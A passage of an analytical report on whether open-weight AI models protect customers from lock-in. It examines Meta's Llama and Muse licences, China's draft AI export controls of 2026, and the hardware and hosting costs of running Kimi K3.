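for year one. The developer makes up to $20,000 on a customer it would otherwise have lost.

If the setup cost were only $30,000, the developer could manage without a commitment. It could charge $30,000 in year one and $60,000 in year two, and the group would still break even because the low first price would make up for the high second one. This fits the other half of Farrell and Gallini's result, that a monopolist facing small setup costs can typically earn as much without committing itself. It also suggests that the business case for open release will weaken as switching between models gets easier.

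Meta published the Llama weights immediately, so hosts could compete from the first day. In the example, immediate release would give the whole $20,000 to the hospital group, and the developer would have to benefit in other ways. Meta, for instance, uses Llama in its own products and can benefit from outside programmers' improvements to it.

### The price of the successor

Suppose the developer has published version 1 and later brings out version 2, which is worth $100,000 a year to the hospital group, and keeps it closed. Moving to it costs the group $10,000. If the group stays with version 1 on an outside host, it is $50,000 a year better off than with no model. It will therefore pay up to

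100,000 − 10,000 − 50,000 = $40,000

for a year of version 2. If the developer had published version 2 as well, hosts would charge about $10,000. The table adds a version 3 worth $160,000 a year, again assuming that moving costs $10,000, running costs stay the same and no other developer offers a comparable model.

| What the developer has published | Most it can charge for a year of version 2 | Most it can charge for a year of version 3 |
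|---|---|---|
| Every version | about $10,000 | about $10,000 |
| Only version 1 | $40,000 | $100,000 |
| Nothing | $90,000 | $150,000 |

The open version 1 still gives the group some protection after the developer closes its later models, because the group can always refuse a new model and keep using the old one. But this option saves the group the same $50,000 on each new model, while the developer captures the value of every improvement. The saving would shrink if version 1 became less useful, for example because hosts stopped offering it. Competition from other developers would lower the prices of all the closed models, but a safeguard against monopoly has to work without competition.

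Customers who foresee this will count only on the version they already have. If setup cost $150,000, the group would have to use version 1 for three years at hosts' prices to recover it. A group that expects to need a better model after two years has reason to start only if it trusts the developer to publish one.

The chip industry went through something similar. IBM wanted a second source for the Intel processors in its personal computers, and in 1982 Intel agreed to exchange designs with its rival AMD. AMD made Intel's processors up to the 286. When Intel introduced the 386 in 1985, it kept the design to itself. AMD could still make the older chips, but it did not sell its own 386 until 1991, and the two companies disputed for years whether Intel had broken the agreement. People who download a model's weights have no such contract to sue on.

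### What the Llama licence holds back

In the example, hosts can run version 1 without asking the developer, as Apache 2.0 allows. Meta wrote its own licence for Llama and kept more control than it would have under Apache 2.0.

From Llama 2 onwards, any company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users needed separate permission from Meta to use the models. Fortune's *Meta's new A.I. is an open-source breakthrough with fine print* (2023) named Snapchat, TikTok and WeChat as services at or near the limit, and quoted an analyst who thought Meta wanted to stop large competitors from benefiting. Google, one of the biggest potential hosts, is also far above the limit, so it could offer Llama only by agreement with Meta.

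Meta applies the user limit separately to each version. Under the Llama 3.2 licence, it counts users in the calendar month before that version's release. A company that grows past 700 million users afterwards keeps its rights to Llama 3.2 but needs permission to use the next version, when Meta would have the most reason to refuse.

Meta's terms for Llama 2 also forbade using the model to improve any other large language model, so a user who followed them could not have used it to develop an independent successor. Meta relaxed this rule with Llama 3.1, provided the new model's name began with "Llama". Joelle Pineau, who led Meta's AI research, defended the restrictions as a balance between the benefits of sharing and the potential costs to Meta's business, according to SoylentNews' *Meta's AI research head wants open source licensing to change*.

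Meta can also end the licence of anyone who breaches it. ConductAtlas, a service that monitors companies' legal terms, points out that the user must then delete the Llama weights and anything made from them, which could badly disrupt a business that runs on them. Users must also follow an acceptable use policy that Meta keeps on its own website. A customer who complies is fairly safe, because Meta cannot end the licence just because its strategy changes. The danger for a hospital or bank is a dispute over whether it has complied, since its lawyers might tell it to stop using the model until the dispute was over.

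Meta's Llama 4 terms were stricter for Europeans. Meta withheld the rights to multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from companies and individuals based in the European Union, and every Llama 4 model was multimodal. A French hospital that built its own system on Llama 3.1 in July 2024 could keep it, but nine months later it had no right to run Llama 4 on its own, although it could still use other companies' products that contained Llama 4.

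### Muse Spark, closed and then open

Llama 4 disappointed its users in April 2025, and Meta delayed the largest model in the family, Behemoth, because it did badly in internal tests. Meta then spent $14.3 billion on a 49% stake in the data company Scale AI and put Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, in charge of a new laboratory. In July, Wang and others at the laboratory discussed dropping Behemoth and building a closed model instead, according to a New York Times report cited in Exame's *Meta pode mudar de rota e abandonar código aberto* (2025). OpenAI, meanwhile, was preparing an open model, gpt-oss.

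Later that month Zuckerberg wrote that, for safety reasons, Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" as AI approached superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability (Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful about what we choose to open-source'*).

On 8 April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark, the new laboratory's first model, and kept its weights private. Kahn (2026) reports that in Meta's own tests it was competitive with the leading models but did not surpass them overall. Zuckerberg said the Muse family would include new open models in future, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026). When VentureBeat asked whether there would be more open Llama models, a spokesperson answered: "Our current Llama models will continue to be available as open source." Bender calls this a non-answer,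 but it accurately describes what an open release guarantees. *Life After Llama* reports concern among developers, many of whom had built projects on Llama. They could keep running those projects but could no longer count on the upgrades they had expected.

Bender suggests two explanations for the change. Meta may have used openness to make rivals' products cheap and ordinary, and no longer wanted that once it hoped to sell a strong product of its own. Or the failure of Llama 4 may have made Meta reluctant to release unfinished work that outsiders could ridicule. The commercial explanation gained some support in the following months, when Meta began charging for access to Muse models and Zuckerberg's 2024 argument that open release cost Meta no revenue stopped being true.

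Meta then returned to open release, at least in part. On 10 August 2026 it released Muse Glimmer under Apache 2.0. The model has 30 billion weights and runs on a single good consumer graphics card. Meta had distilled it from the closed Muse Spark. The same day, Meta said it would publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, its most advanced model on the market (Nolan, 2026, *Meta embraces open-source AI models again*).

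Zuckerberg argues in Meta's essay *The Future is for Everyone* that safety depends on a balance of power and that nobody should trust a single benevolent superintelligence or the few people who control it. He writes that one person with a superintelligent lawyer would win unfairly in court, but that justice would improve if everyone had one. This works only if the lawyers are about equally good, and opponents with newer models and more hardware would have better ones. Much of the essay also describes services that Meta would run itself, without giving users the weights, including free versions for billions of people and an auction for extra computing power.

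He also argued that American developers face stricter limits on training data than their Chinese rivals, and asked Washington to loosen them, according to Mint's *Meta open sources Muse Glimmer AI model*. Nolan suggests that Meta was trying to regain momentum after its recent models had fallen short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's, and that openness gave it a political argument for government support.

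Meta delivered the larger model on 15 October, announcing it in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). The announcement gives no version number, but this is presumably the promised 1.2 with extra safety training. Meta had already released Muse Spark 1.3 on 2 September, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026), and had also launched a more advanced closed model, Muse Wonder. TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* reports that Wang said Meta generally does not open its most advanced technology, for security and performance reasons.

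The new licence is also stricter towards hosts than Llama's. A business with more than $20 million in revenue over the previous twelve months must sign a separate agreement with Meta before selling access to the model, according to Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media*. DeepSeek's licences set no such limit. Most customers would need a host to run a model with 816 billion weights, and the hosts big enough to serve a hospital group are likely to be over the threshold. Seven services offered the model at launch, so customers had a real choice, but Meta has a say in the terms on which the larger ones compete. In the worked example, the price in year two would then depend partly on the developer, which second-sourcing is supposed to prevent.

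### What could hold a company to its next release

Meta kept its promise about Muse Spark within ten weeks. Reputation works as a commitment only when outsiders can tell that a promise has been broken, and here they could have, because Meta had publicly named a particular model. Broader statements had little effect. OpenAI's founders never said what "broadly and evenly distributed" would require them to publish, and Zuckerberg's "generation after generation" had no date or penalty attached.

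How much a company loses by breaking a promise of openness also matters. OpenAI's openness helped it recruit researchers in 2015, but it later won hundreds of millions of users with closed models. Meta drew criticism from developers in April 2026, and four months later it was publishing weights again. Perhaps the criticism contributed, but Meta's trouble catching up with its rivals and its wish for help from Washington would explain the change just as well. Meta also gave up fairly little by keeping its promise, because it had newer models to sell by the time it published the old one.

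Commercial interest has predicted the companies' releases better than their promises have, though it has favoured openness at some times and closed models at others. OpenAI returned to open weights after DeepSeek had shown how popular they could be. Meta published Llama while it was trying to catch up with OpenAI. The failure of Llama 4 then led it to a very expensive laboratory and a closed product that might repay the investment, but it returned to openness when it was behind again. Two companies are too few to establish a rule. Both now open a smaller or older model and keep their best one closed, as Google does with its open Gemma and closed Gemini models.

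That practice may well last, because the companies lose little by it, and it would considerably reduce customers' lock-in. But a company close to a monopoly would have less reason to continue it, since it would have no leader to catch up with and more to lose from hosts undercutting it. The second-sourcing motive would also fade, because it depends on customers who can refuse to buy. In the example, the developer had to reassure the hospital group because the group could walk away from the project. If hospitals could no longer manage without AI, and only one company sold a good model, they would have to accept its terms.

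Unless a binding contract or some other scheme takes the decision out of the company's hands, the safeguard depends on other developers publishing open models if Meta or OpenAI stops. In the week Meta launched Muse Spark as a closed model, Arcee, an American start-up with 26 employees, published an open model with 400 billion weights, built on a budget of $20 million, according to Bender. But most of the strongest open models that year came from Chinese companies, whose freedom to publish depends on their government.

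## China's draft export controls of October 2026: a state's hold on future releases

On 16 October 2026, the day after Meta published Muse Spark Open, China's commerce and science ministries proposed requiring companies to get a licence before sending the country's most advanced AI models abroad. Publishing a model's weights would count as sending it abroad. The ministries also promised to make licences for open releases almost automatic, so observers disagree about whether the proposal would end China's large open releases or protect them.

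The proposal matters far beyond China because Chinese companies supply most of the strongest open-weight models. They made all five open models in Artificial Analysis' June comparison, and Meta presented Muse Spark Open only as the most capable open model from the United States. Chinese models are also widely used. GLM-5.2 took nearly 7% of OpenRouter traffic within about two weeks of its release, and Alibaba's Qwen models rank among the most downloaded open-weight families, according to the Bloomberg reporters Ding and Anderson. Having several developers to choose from normally protects customers if one stops publishing, but that protection is weaker when one government has authority over nearly all of them.

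### What the draft covers

China keeps a catalogue of technologies that companies may export only with a licence or not at all. ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, describes it as a list of technologies that give China leverage because it dominates their production. Recent additions mostly concerned rare earths, magnets and battery materials. In 2020 Beijing added algorithms after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

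The new proposal from China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM), *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), or Announcement 48, would add 40 technologies to the country's export controls, 23 of them in AI. It would ban exports of six of the AI technologies and require a licence for the other 17.

For open release, the important item is the "core technology" of large models, which would need a licence. Besides weights, this includes source code, the model's architecture, important intermediate versions saved during training, and methods for training and running the model efficiently. According to the law firm Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), a model would fall under the rule if it met any one of three conditions:

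- its training took at least 10^26 FLOP;
- it has at least two trillion weights;
- it ranks in the global top ten in certain capabilities at the time of export.

The 10^26 FLOP threshold matches the one in the American rule of January 2025 on closed weights, and no Chinese model is near it yet. ChinaTalk cites Epoch AI's estimate that the largest training runs behind released Chinese models used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, a fifth of the threshold.

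The second condition already covers some models. Four Chinese models since mid-2024 have more than two trillion weights: Kimi K3, ERNIE 5.0 and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen 3.8. DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Z.AI have published nothing that large, but ChinaTalk expects their next releases to exceed two trillion, and Alibaba said in September that it planned models of five to ten trillion weights.

Counting weights makes sense for regulating Chinese developers, who are short of chips. Many use a design called mixture of experts, in which the model uses only a small fraction of its weights for any given piece of text. Such a model takes much less computing power to train than its size suggests, so a limit on FLOP alone would miss it. But developers choose how many weights a model has, so one that wanted to avoid a licence could stop at 1.9 trillion.

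The top-ten condition could reach much smaller models. It covers overall performance, specialised abilities, worldwide usage, safety and training efficiency, and the draft does not specify whose rankings count. A cheap model with many users might qualify on usage alone. Because the ranking applies at the time of export, a developer starting to train a model could not know whether it would need a licence to publish it. A developer could also wait until ten better models had overtaken its own and then publish it without triggering this condition, so foreign users would get the model late.

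Sources disagree about how training data affects the rule. The Straits Times, carrying a Bloomberg report, says the size and ranking conditions apply to models trained on "important data", a broad category of information whose leak might endanger national security, the economy or public safety. On that reading, a model trained on ordinary web pages would not be covered. But Akin treats training data as a separate reason for control, and so does the Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), which points out that the exceptions for important data do not exempt a model from the other conditions. Developers would be unwise to rely on the narrower reading.

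The draft would ban the export of models that are used to provide a service and were trained on "core data", the most sensitive category of data in Chinese law. According to Jincheng Tongda & Neal, the controls on training data could apply even if the data never left China.

### Publishing weights as a kind of export

The ministry told reporters that an export takes place when restricted technology moves from inside China to outside, according to answers reprinted in ITHome's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026). The table shows how this would work for a model that needs a licence.

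| How foreigners get access to the model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Through the developer's website, app or programming interface | No licence |
| As a lightweight version on their own devices | No licence |
| From the developer's own cloud servers abroad | Automatic licence possible |
| By installing it on a foreign company's servers | Licence |
| By downloading newly published weights | Automatic licence |
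| By copying weights that are already public | No licence |

The ministry promises to grant an automatic licence more or less as soon as the developer files. The last two rows differ because the exemption covers only technology that has *already* entered the public domain through open release or academic papers. The first publication of a new model is therefore an export.

The procedure could be as light as the American encryption rules of January 2000, under which someone posting source code only had to email officials a web address. But any licence gives officials notice of a release while they can still stop it. According to Akin, the easier procedure is available only for restricted technologies. A model that fell under one of the bans, for example because of its training data, would apparently have no such route to open release.

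The draft restricts open release less than private deals. A Chinese developer would need an ordinary licence to supply a model to one foreign cloud company, but if it published the weights it could expect an automatic licence, and the cloud company could then download them. The draft restricts closed services least, since a developer could sell access to its best model worldwide without filing anything, provided it kept the weights in China. Its customers would then depend on the developer and on Chinese officials, much as Claude Fable 5's customers depended on Anthropic and the US Commerce Department.

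### The registration duty

One part of Announcement 48 did not wait for the consultation. Since 16 October, exporters have had to register before exporting any of the 40 technologies, and the duty lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect. It also covers exports that had begun but not finished. MOFCOM names four situations that require registration:

- transferring ownership of the technology abroad;
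- licensing Chinese technology for use abroad;
- a change that puts a Chinese technology's owner or controller outside China;
- anything else that the ministry specifies later.

Jincheng Tongda & Neal gives the licensing of model weights as an example of the second situation. Companies must decide for themselves whether the duty applies to them. If it does, they tell the ministry who will receive the technology, in which country, for what purpose and at what price. These questions are hard to answer for a file that anyone can download, but ChinaTalk notes that the form also has a space for exports made without a contract, which may be meant for open releases. According to ChinaTalk, no earlier revision of the catalogue came with such a duty, and Beijing wants the data to help it decide what to license.

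The duty to register appears to cover open releases. On 22 October one of the state broadcaster's social media accounts reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed open releases and overseas licensing, according to ITHome's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*. The account had an interest in showing that the system worked, and ITHome does not say which models were involved or how long registration took. DeepSeek had no model above two trillion weights, so it presumably registered because of a ranking or as a precaution. At least two open developers could therefore still publish in the first week.

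### Does the draft end large open releases or favour them?

AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) presents the proposal as another attempt by Beijing to limit transfers of tools it considers vital to competing with Washington. The Straits Times expects the restrictions to hamper Chinese AI development, since developers are training ever larger models. Alex Colville of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute warns that the new requirements could delay or prevent partnerships between Chinese developers and global cloud companies. He also thinks it is unclear what immediate clearance would mean in practice, according to Shivam's *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (2026).

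Colville's worry about cloud partnerships applies best to models whose weights are private and to those whose licences require large hosts to sign a separate agreement. A cloud company needs no partnership to host a model published under a permissive licence.

The opposite case comes mainly from the Chinese government and its press. Global Times' *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China* (2026), a commentary in a state newspaper, accuses foreign media of overemphasising the word "controls" and ignoring what stays open. It cites the automatic licences, the exemption for published technology and the ministry's statement that companies could still export the vast majority of AI technologies freely. The commentary is not neutral, but all three points match the ministry's statements.

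The draft is also milder than some options officials had discussed. In July, Capacity's *China reportedly weighs up AI and chip export controls* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that the ministry had consulted companies including Alibaba and ByteDance about limiting foreigners' ability to download weights. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* (2026) reports that the options in those closed-door talks, which began in June, ran from light registration to keeping the most capable future models inside China. The last option would be hard to combine with any open release. If a developer published weights only for Chinese users, one of them could soon post a copy abroad, much as someone leaked LLaMA a week after Meta announced it. To keep a model in the country, officials would have to stop its developer from releasing the weights to other Chinese companies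 too.

The text of the draft favours open release more than the headlines suggested, provided that automatic licences really are automatic. If officials consider a model unusually valuable or dangerous, the ministry might approve it on filing like any other, or it might find a reason to examine it more closely. Akin notes that the ministry has not released all the details of the easier procedures, and Jincheng Tongda & Neal warns companies not to treat those procedures as already in force.

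### After the consultation

The comment period closed on 15 November. On 3 December, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the changes as proposals and called the AI exemption "limited".

Earlier revisions took six months to a year. The ministry opened one consultation on 2 January 2025, according to Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies*, and announced the result on 15 July, as Xinhua's *China revises catalog of technologies subject to export controls* (2025) reported. The revision before that began with a draft at the end of 2022 and ended on 21 December 2023. At a similar pace, the AI rules would become final between April and October 2027, and the registration duty would stay in force until then.

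The 2023 revision also gives Chinese developers some reason to hope for concessions on the 2026 draft. Duan, Lu and colleagues (2024) report in *因时而变* that officials narrowed or clarified several new entries on advanced technologies after companies commented on the draft of that revision. The whole catalogue shrank from 164 to 134 entries. But the ministry says it consulted major companies before publishing the 2026 draft, so it may already have made the concessions it was willing to make.

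Smaller open releases have continued. According to unwire.hk's *中國電信用華為晶片預訓練 Xing4.1-Preview 動用 8,192 顆* (2026), the state-owned phone company China Telecom described an open-weight model, Xing4.1-Preview, at the end of November, which it had trained on 8,192 Huawei chips. The model has 285 billion weights, about a seventh of the draft's limit. Its release suggests that the government does not object to open weights as such, but it is little evidence of how officials would treat a leading model ten times as large.

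### What developers did, and why

Ding and Anderson reported on 17 November that Alibaba had introduced its latest flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights. This was a more serious change for foreign companies than the filing rules, because Qwen had been one of the most widely used families of open models. Airbnb could keep using the Alibaba model in its customer support system but could not download the new flagship to replace it.

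Alibaba was already moving in this direction when the draft came out a month earlier. Before Meta's return to open weights in August, Alderson observed in *Open weights are quietly closing up* that Alibaba was increasingly offering new models first, and sometimes only, through its own paid interface. He also noted stricter licences elsewhere, such as Moonshot's requirement that products with more than 100 million monthly users, or $20 million in monthly revenue, prominently display the name Kimi K2.6. DeepSeek made its terms more permissive, but Alderson thought the general trend was towards closing. He thought this was because training is expensive and the developers are commercial companies.

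The draft also gave developers a reason to publish quickly. ChinaTalk points out that it exempts technology already in the public domain, so a company planning a very large open model would do well to release it before the rules became final. Alibaba did not do so, which makes a commercial motive more likely. Political pressure is still possible, because Alibaba had been in talks with the ministry since the summer and might not have wanted to annoy officials. Ding and Anderson report no explanation from Alibaba.

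The government's influence is easier to see where developers have weakened their models' hacking abilities. Tencent did this to Hy4 before releasing it in early November, and Moonshot did something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro. The draft would ban exports of AI technology that can generate malicious code for attacks on critical infrastructure or on military and government systems, and would require a licence to export advanced tools that find software flaws. Developers have little commercial reason to make a model worse at a skill that programmers value, so fear of the ban is a plausible motive.

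The draft is probably not the only reason. CrowdStrike, a security company, reported in October that hackers had used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries. In August, two months before the draft, Z.AI published the weights of GLM-5.3 after reviewing the model for security problems and warning organisations about flaws in their systems. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, said that models were getting close to the point where their hacking ability, and soon their biological ability, could do real harm. Hy4 came out less than a month after the draft, so Tencent either made late adjustments or had started earlier for other reasons.

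Developers can weaken a model's hacking ability by leaving material on attacks out of its training data. Xiaojian Li, founder of the safety company Fangcun AI, calls this a good but not perfect balance between cost and effectiveness. The method also affects only new models. Attackers can keep using the version of Kimi K3 that Moonshot released in July, and so can security teams that want to run a capable model on their own machines.

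### The state's hold on the next model

Like American export law, the draft does not restrict published weights, and Shivam notes that it would not by itself oblige companies to stop using Chinese models they had already downloaded. The ministry has in effect conceded that it cannot recall past releases. It gives up little by doing so, because it can still control the models that Chinese developers have not yet published, and users will want those as the old ones become outdated.

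A government licensing system can stop a developer that wants to publish a model, and all its domestic competitors at the same time. Meta, by contrast, closed a model by choice, and a competitor with other interests could still publish one. Moving abroad may not help. ChinaTalk connects the registration rule on changes of control to Manus, a Chinese start-up that had moved to Singapore and agreed in December 2025 to sell itself to Meta. A Chinese security review then led to the reversal of the deal. On ChinaTalk's reading, similar deals would in future need an export licence, and a company could not escape the rules by registering in another country.

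The ministry could also tighten the controls without a new law. It can issue a notice adding situations that require registration, and it can revise the catalogue again, as it has done several times since 2001. It has promised to remove technologies that are no longer advanced, which would free older models for release but keep the newest ones controlled.

Washington also has proposals to keep Chinese models out of American systems. Together the two governments could leave American companies with a shrinking choice of new open models, though every copy already downloaded would still work. Gradient Flow did not expect Chinese open models to disappear, but advised companies that depend on one to keep a backup provider and to stop assuming that Alibaba, Z.AI or DeepSeek would release every new model worldwide, at once and with its weights. For an American hospital, the nearest open substitute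 might now be Muse Spark Open, which large hosts can sell only with Meta's agreement.

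## Kimi K3: who can run the largest open model

Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026, and anyone can download them for free. But running a single copy takes at least eight of the best data-centre chips, which together cost about $630,000 a year to rent. Almost everyone who uses K3 therefore relies on a company that has the hardware, and Moonshot's licence gives it a say over most of the companies that sell access.

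K3 is strong enough to be worth having, so it is a good test of whether holding a model's weights gives people usable power. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) acknowledges that the model trails Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overall. But Artificial Analysis rates it comparable to Claude Opus 4.8, according to Reuters' *Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over K3 revenue sharing*. Five weeks before K3's launch, on the day the US government cut off Fable 5, the best open models were twelve points behind Opus 4.8.

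### How many chips one copy needs

A computer has to keep a model's weights in fast memory to run it at a useful speed. The space they take up depends on how many bits the computer uses to store each weight (eight bits make a byte). The table shows how much memory 2.8 trillion weights need, and how many chips with 288 gigabytes each, like AMD's MI355X, it would take just to hold them.

| Bits per weight | Memory for the weights | Chips needed to hold them |
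|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2.8 terabytes | 10 |
| 4 | 1.4 terabytes | 5 |

Moonshot trained K3 to work at four bits and published it that way, so an eight-bit copy would take twice the memory without being more accurate. *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026) gives the download size as 1.56 terabytes. This is more than four bits per parameter would require, presumably because Moonshot kept some parts at higher precision.

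The chips also need memory for the text they are processing. AMD calculates that, with K3 spread over eight MI355X chips, the weights fill 191 of the 288 gigabytes on each one. A conversation of the maximum length, a million tokens (word fragments), takes up another 14 gigabytes per chip. The eight chips therefore have room for about six such conversations at once, before counting the memory that the software needs. Chips usually come in servers of eight, and the cloud company DigitalOcean calls such a server the practical unit for running K3.

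Compression to four bits per weight let people run the smallest LLaMA model on laptops in 2023, but Moonshot has already compressed K3 that far. Compressing it to two bits would still leave 700 gigabytes, far more than any consumer graphics card holds, and would probably make its answers worse.

K3 is cheaper to run than its size suggests because it is a mixture-of-experts model. Moonshot AI says the model uses 104 billion weights for any one token, under 4% of the total. This reduces the arithmetic but not the memory needed, because the next token may need different weights.

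A hobbyist could keep K3 on an ordinary computer's drive and load only the weights each token needs. At four bits each, those 104 billion weights take up 52 gigabytes, which a fast consumer drive reads in about five seconds. K3 always writes out its reasoning before it answers, so a reply might run to 5,000 tokens and take about seven hours. Better software could shorten this by reusing some weights between tokens, but probably not by enough for everyday work.

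vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), by the developers of a popular free program for running models, reports that K3 barely fits on a server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips. Older chips have less memory, so one copy needs more of them. The next table combines vLLM's advice with the settings in SGLang's *Kimi K3*, the manual of a similar program.

| Chip | Maker | Chips for one copy of K3 |
|---|---|---|
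| B300 or GB300 | Nvidia | 8 |
| MI350X or MI355X | AMD | 8 |
| B200 or GB200 | Nvidia | 16 |
| H200 | Nvidia | 16 to 32 |
| H100 | Nvidia | 32 |
| Ascend A3 or 950 | Huawei | 32 |

NVIDIA's *Kimi-K3* gives a recipe for running the model on 32 H200 chips, but *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB* describes a working setup with half as many.

Moonshot recommends far more hardware than these minimums, with 64 or more chips linked so closely that they work almost as a single machine, because K3 runs more efficiently that way. Eight chips are enough to run K3, but a company that wants to serve many customers at a competitive price needs a much larger installation. vLLM similarly advises using several servers for production traffic.

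### Renting, buying or paying by the token

Runpod, a cloud company, rents out eight B300 chips for $71.92 an hour, or about $1,730 a day and $630,000 a year. Storing the files costs about $100 more a month. A customer could save money by switching the server on only when needed, but K3 takes about half an hour to start up even after the 20 to 30 minutes of downloading, so each session would cost at least $36 before the model was ready to use. At the same price per chip, the 64 chips that Moonshot recommends would cost about $5 million a year.

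Sellers rarely publish prices for such servers, but one with eight chips probably costs between half a million and a million dollars, plus electricity, cooling and staff. Buying would become cheaper than renting after roughly one to two years of constant use.

Most customers would do better to buy K3's output from Moonshot than to run the model themselves. Moonshot charges $3 per million tokens of new input and $15 per million tokens of output. vLLM generated 118 tokens per second for a single user on 16 GB300 chips, without a shortcut that speeds up generation. If Runpod's eight chips could match that, one person using them around the clock would get about 10 million tokens a day, for which Moonshot would charge about $150. The server costs more than ten times as much a day.

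Running K3 privately saves money only if many people share the server. At $15 per million output tokens, a day's rent would buy 115 million tokens. To break even, a hospital group with 2,000 employees would need each of them to generate about 58,000 tokens a day, or around 43,000 words. The threshold would be lower if input charges were counted, since a customer who runs the model doesn't pay them, but few hospitals would get near it.

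### A model that fits on one machine

Meta's small open model, Muse Glimmer, takes up 15 gigabytes when quantized to four bits, about a hundredth of K3's size. Anyone with a good consumer graphics card can run it without a host or an internet connection, and it would survive a ban about as well as PGP would have.

Glimmer's owner has an excellent safeguard, but the model is modest. It is good enough for transcribing notes but probably not for defending a network against an attacker with K3. The owner of a small model can often choose one fine-tuned for a particular job, which narrows the gap with larger models for that job but not in general.

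### Hosts, and what they owe Moonshot

Customers who cannot run K3 themselves can choose between hosts, which all offer the same model and so compete mainly on price, speed and reliability. Two 2025 studies cited in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) found that open models cost 70% to 90% less to use than equally capable closed ones.

Competition among hosts started weakly with K3. On the day Moonshot released the weights, Willison found seven providers on OpenRouter, most of them charging exactly Moonshot's prices. New models are often scarce at first, so this may change as hosts add capacity, but the licence is another reason for the weak competition. Like Meta's licence for Muse Spark Open, it requires hosts to make a separate agreement with the developer if they and their affiliates together have more than $20 million in revenue over twelve months.

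Interconnected, a technology newsletter, calls this threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud company that resells models exceeds it. Companies that use K3 only internally still need no agreement. At Runpod's price, a new host could also rent three clusters of 64 chips for about $15 million a year and stay under the limit. But if it undercut Moonshot and attracted many customers, it would soon exceed the limit.

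Reuters reported in August that Moonshot was asking Microsoft, Amazon and Google for up to 30% of what they earned from K3 on their clouds. The talks were at an early stage, and the companies had not settled how to split the revenue, who could see what data, or how to audit customers' usage. Moonshot had already signed similar agreements with some smaller cloud companies.

A 30% share puts a limit on how far competition can push prices down. A host that spends $10,000 on serving a customer must charge at least

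10,000 ÷ 0.7 ≈ $14,300

to cover its costs after paying Moonshot. In the earlier example of a hospital group that builds its records system on an AI model, this would raise the second-year price by $4,300. The group would still pay far less than the $60,000 that a monopolist could charge. The bigger risk lies in the next agreement, because Moonshot could ask for a larger share once customers had settled on K3, and most hosts could not legally continue without its consent.

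The licence also makes K3 easier for governments to control, a change Interconnected summarises as "with revenue comes regulability". Sanctions may not cover downloading weights, but a contract to pay a Chinese company for the right to sell its model is clearly a business transaction. The Commerce Department has a little-used power to block technology transactions with "foreign adversary" companies, and sanctions would also forbid the contract.

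This gives customers who run K3 themselves an advantage over those who use a host. An American hospital could rent chips and install the model without signing anything with Moonshot. Google Cloud publishes instructions for doing this on its machines, and tells customers to check first that their use complies with the licence. If Washington sanctioned Moonshot, a large host would have to stop selling K3, but a hospital with its own copy would have a much better legal argument for continuing to use it, unless the sanctions also banned using it.

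Moonshot has good reasons for these terms. It plans to list its shares, and training K3 was expensive. It also lacks the computing power to meet demand without outside hosts, and had to pause new sign-ups after the launch. Under a fully permissive licence, those hosts would keep all the money they made.

### Who owns the hardware

K3's hosts compete with each other but depend on a few suppliers. Nvidia, which is also buying Hugging Face, makes most of the chips in the hardware table above, and AMD and Huawei make the rest. Baseten, a host that got the weights early to prepare for launch day, chose Nvidia systems that link 72 chips in one rack. DigitalOcean used both Nvidia and AMD.

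*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) presents a dataset of 500 large AI computer systems. About 75% of the computing power in the dataset was in the United States and about 15% in China. Companies owned around 80% of it, up from 40% in 2019, while the share owned by governments and universities fell. The data go up to March 2025 and cover only an estimated 10% to 20% of the world's capacity, so the exact shares are uncertain, but the concentration is too strong for a moderately better sample to reverse it.

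Cloud companies rent out many of the chips they own, so a university in Kenya can rent eight chips in Virginia the same day. But the cloud company can refuse the booking, raise the price, or obey an export order, as Anthropic did in June. A customer who turns to open weights to avoid depending on a model company may end up depending on a cloud company, and Microsoft, Amazon and Google are all large cloud companies with a stake in closed models.

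### The argument that openness does not redistribute power

*Why 'Open' AI Systems Are Actually Closed, and Why This Matters*, a 2024 paper by David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West, makes a general version of this criticism. It accepts that the most open AI projects let outsiders inspect, reuse and extend a system, but argues that this does not by itself change who controls AI. Building and deploying AI at scale also takes data, labour, software frameworks and computing power, which a few companies dominate.

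They also think openness can strengthen these companies, and they look instead to measures such as antitrust enforcement and privacy law. When outsiders build on a company's tools, the company gets free improvements and a supply of engineers who already know its systems. The company can also use talk of openness to argue against regulation. One of their points, as summarised in *Open AI in the Wild* (Lee, Howison and colleagues, 2026), is that even "maximally open" releases do not democratise research, since it still requires data-centre-scale computing.

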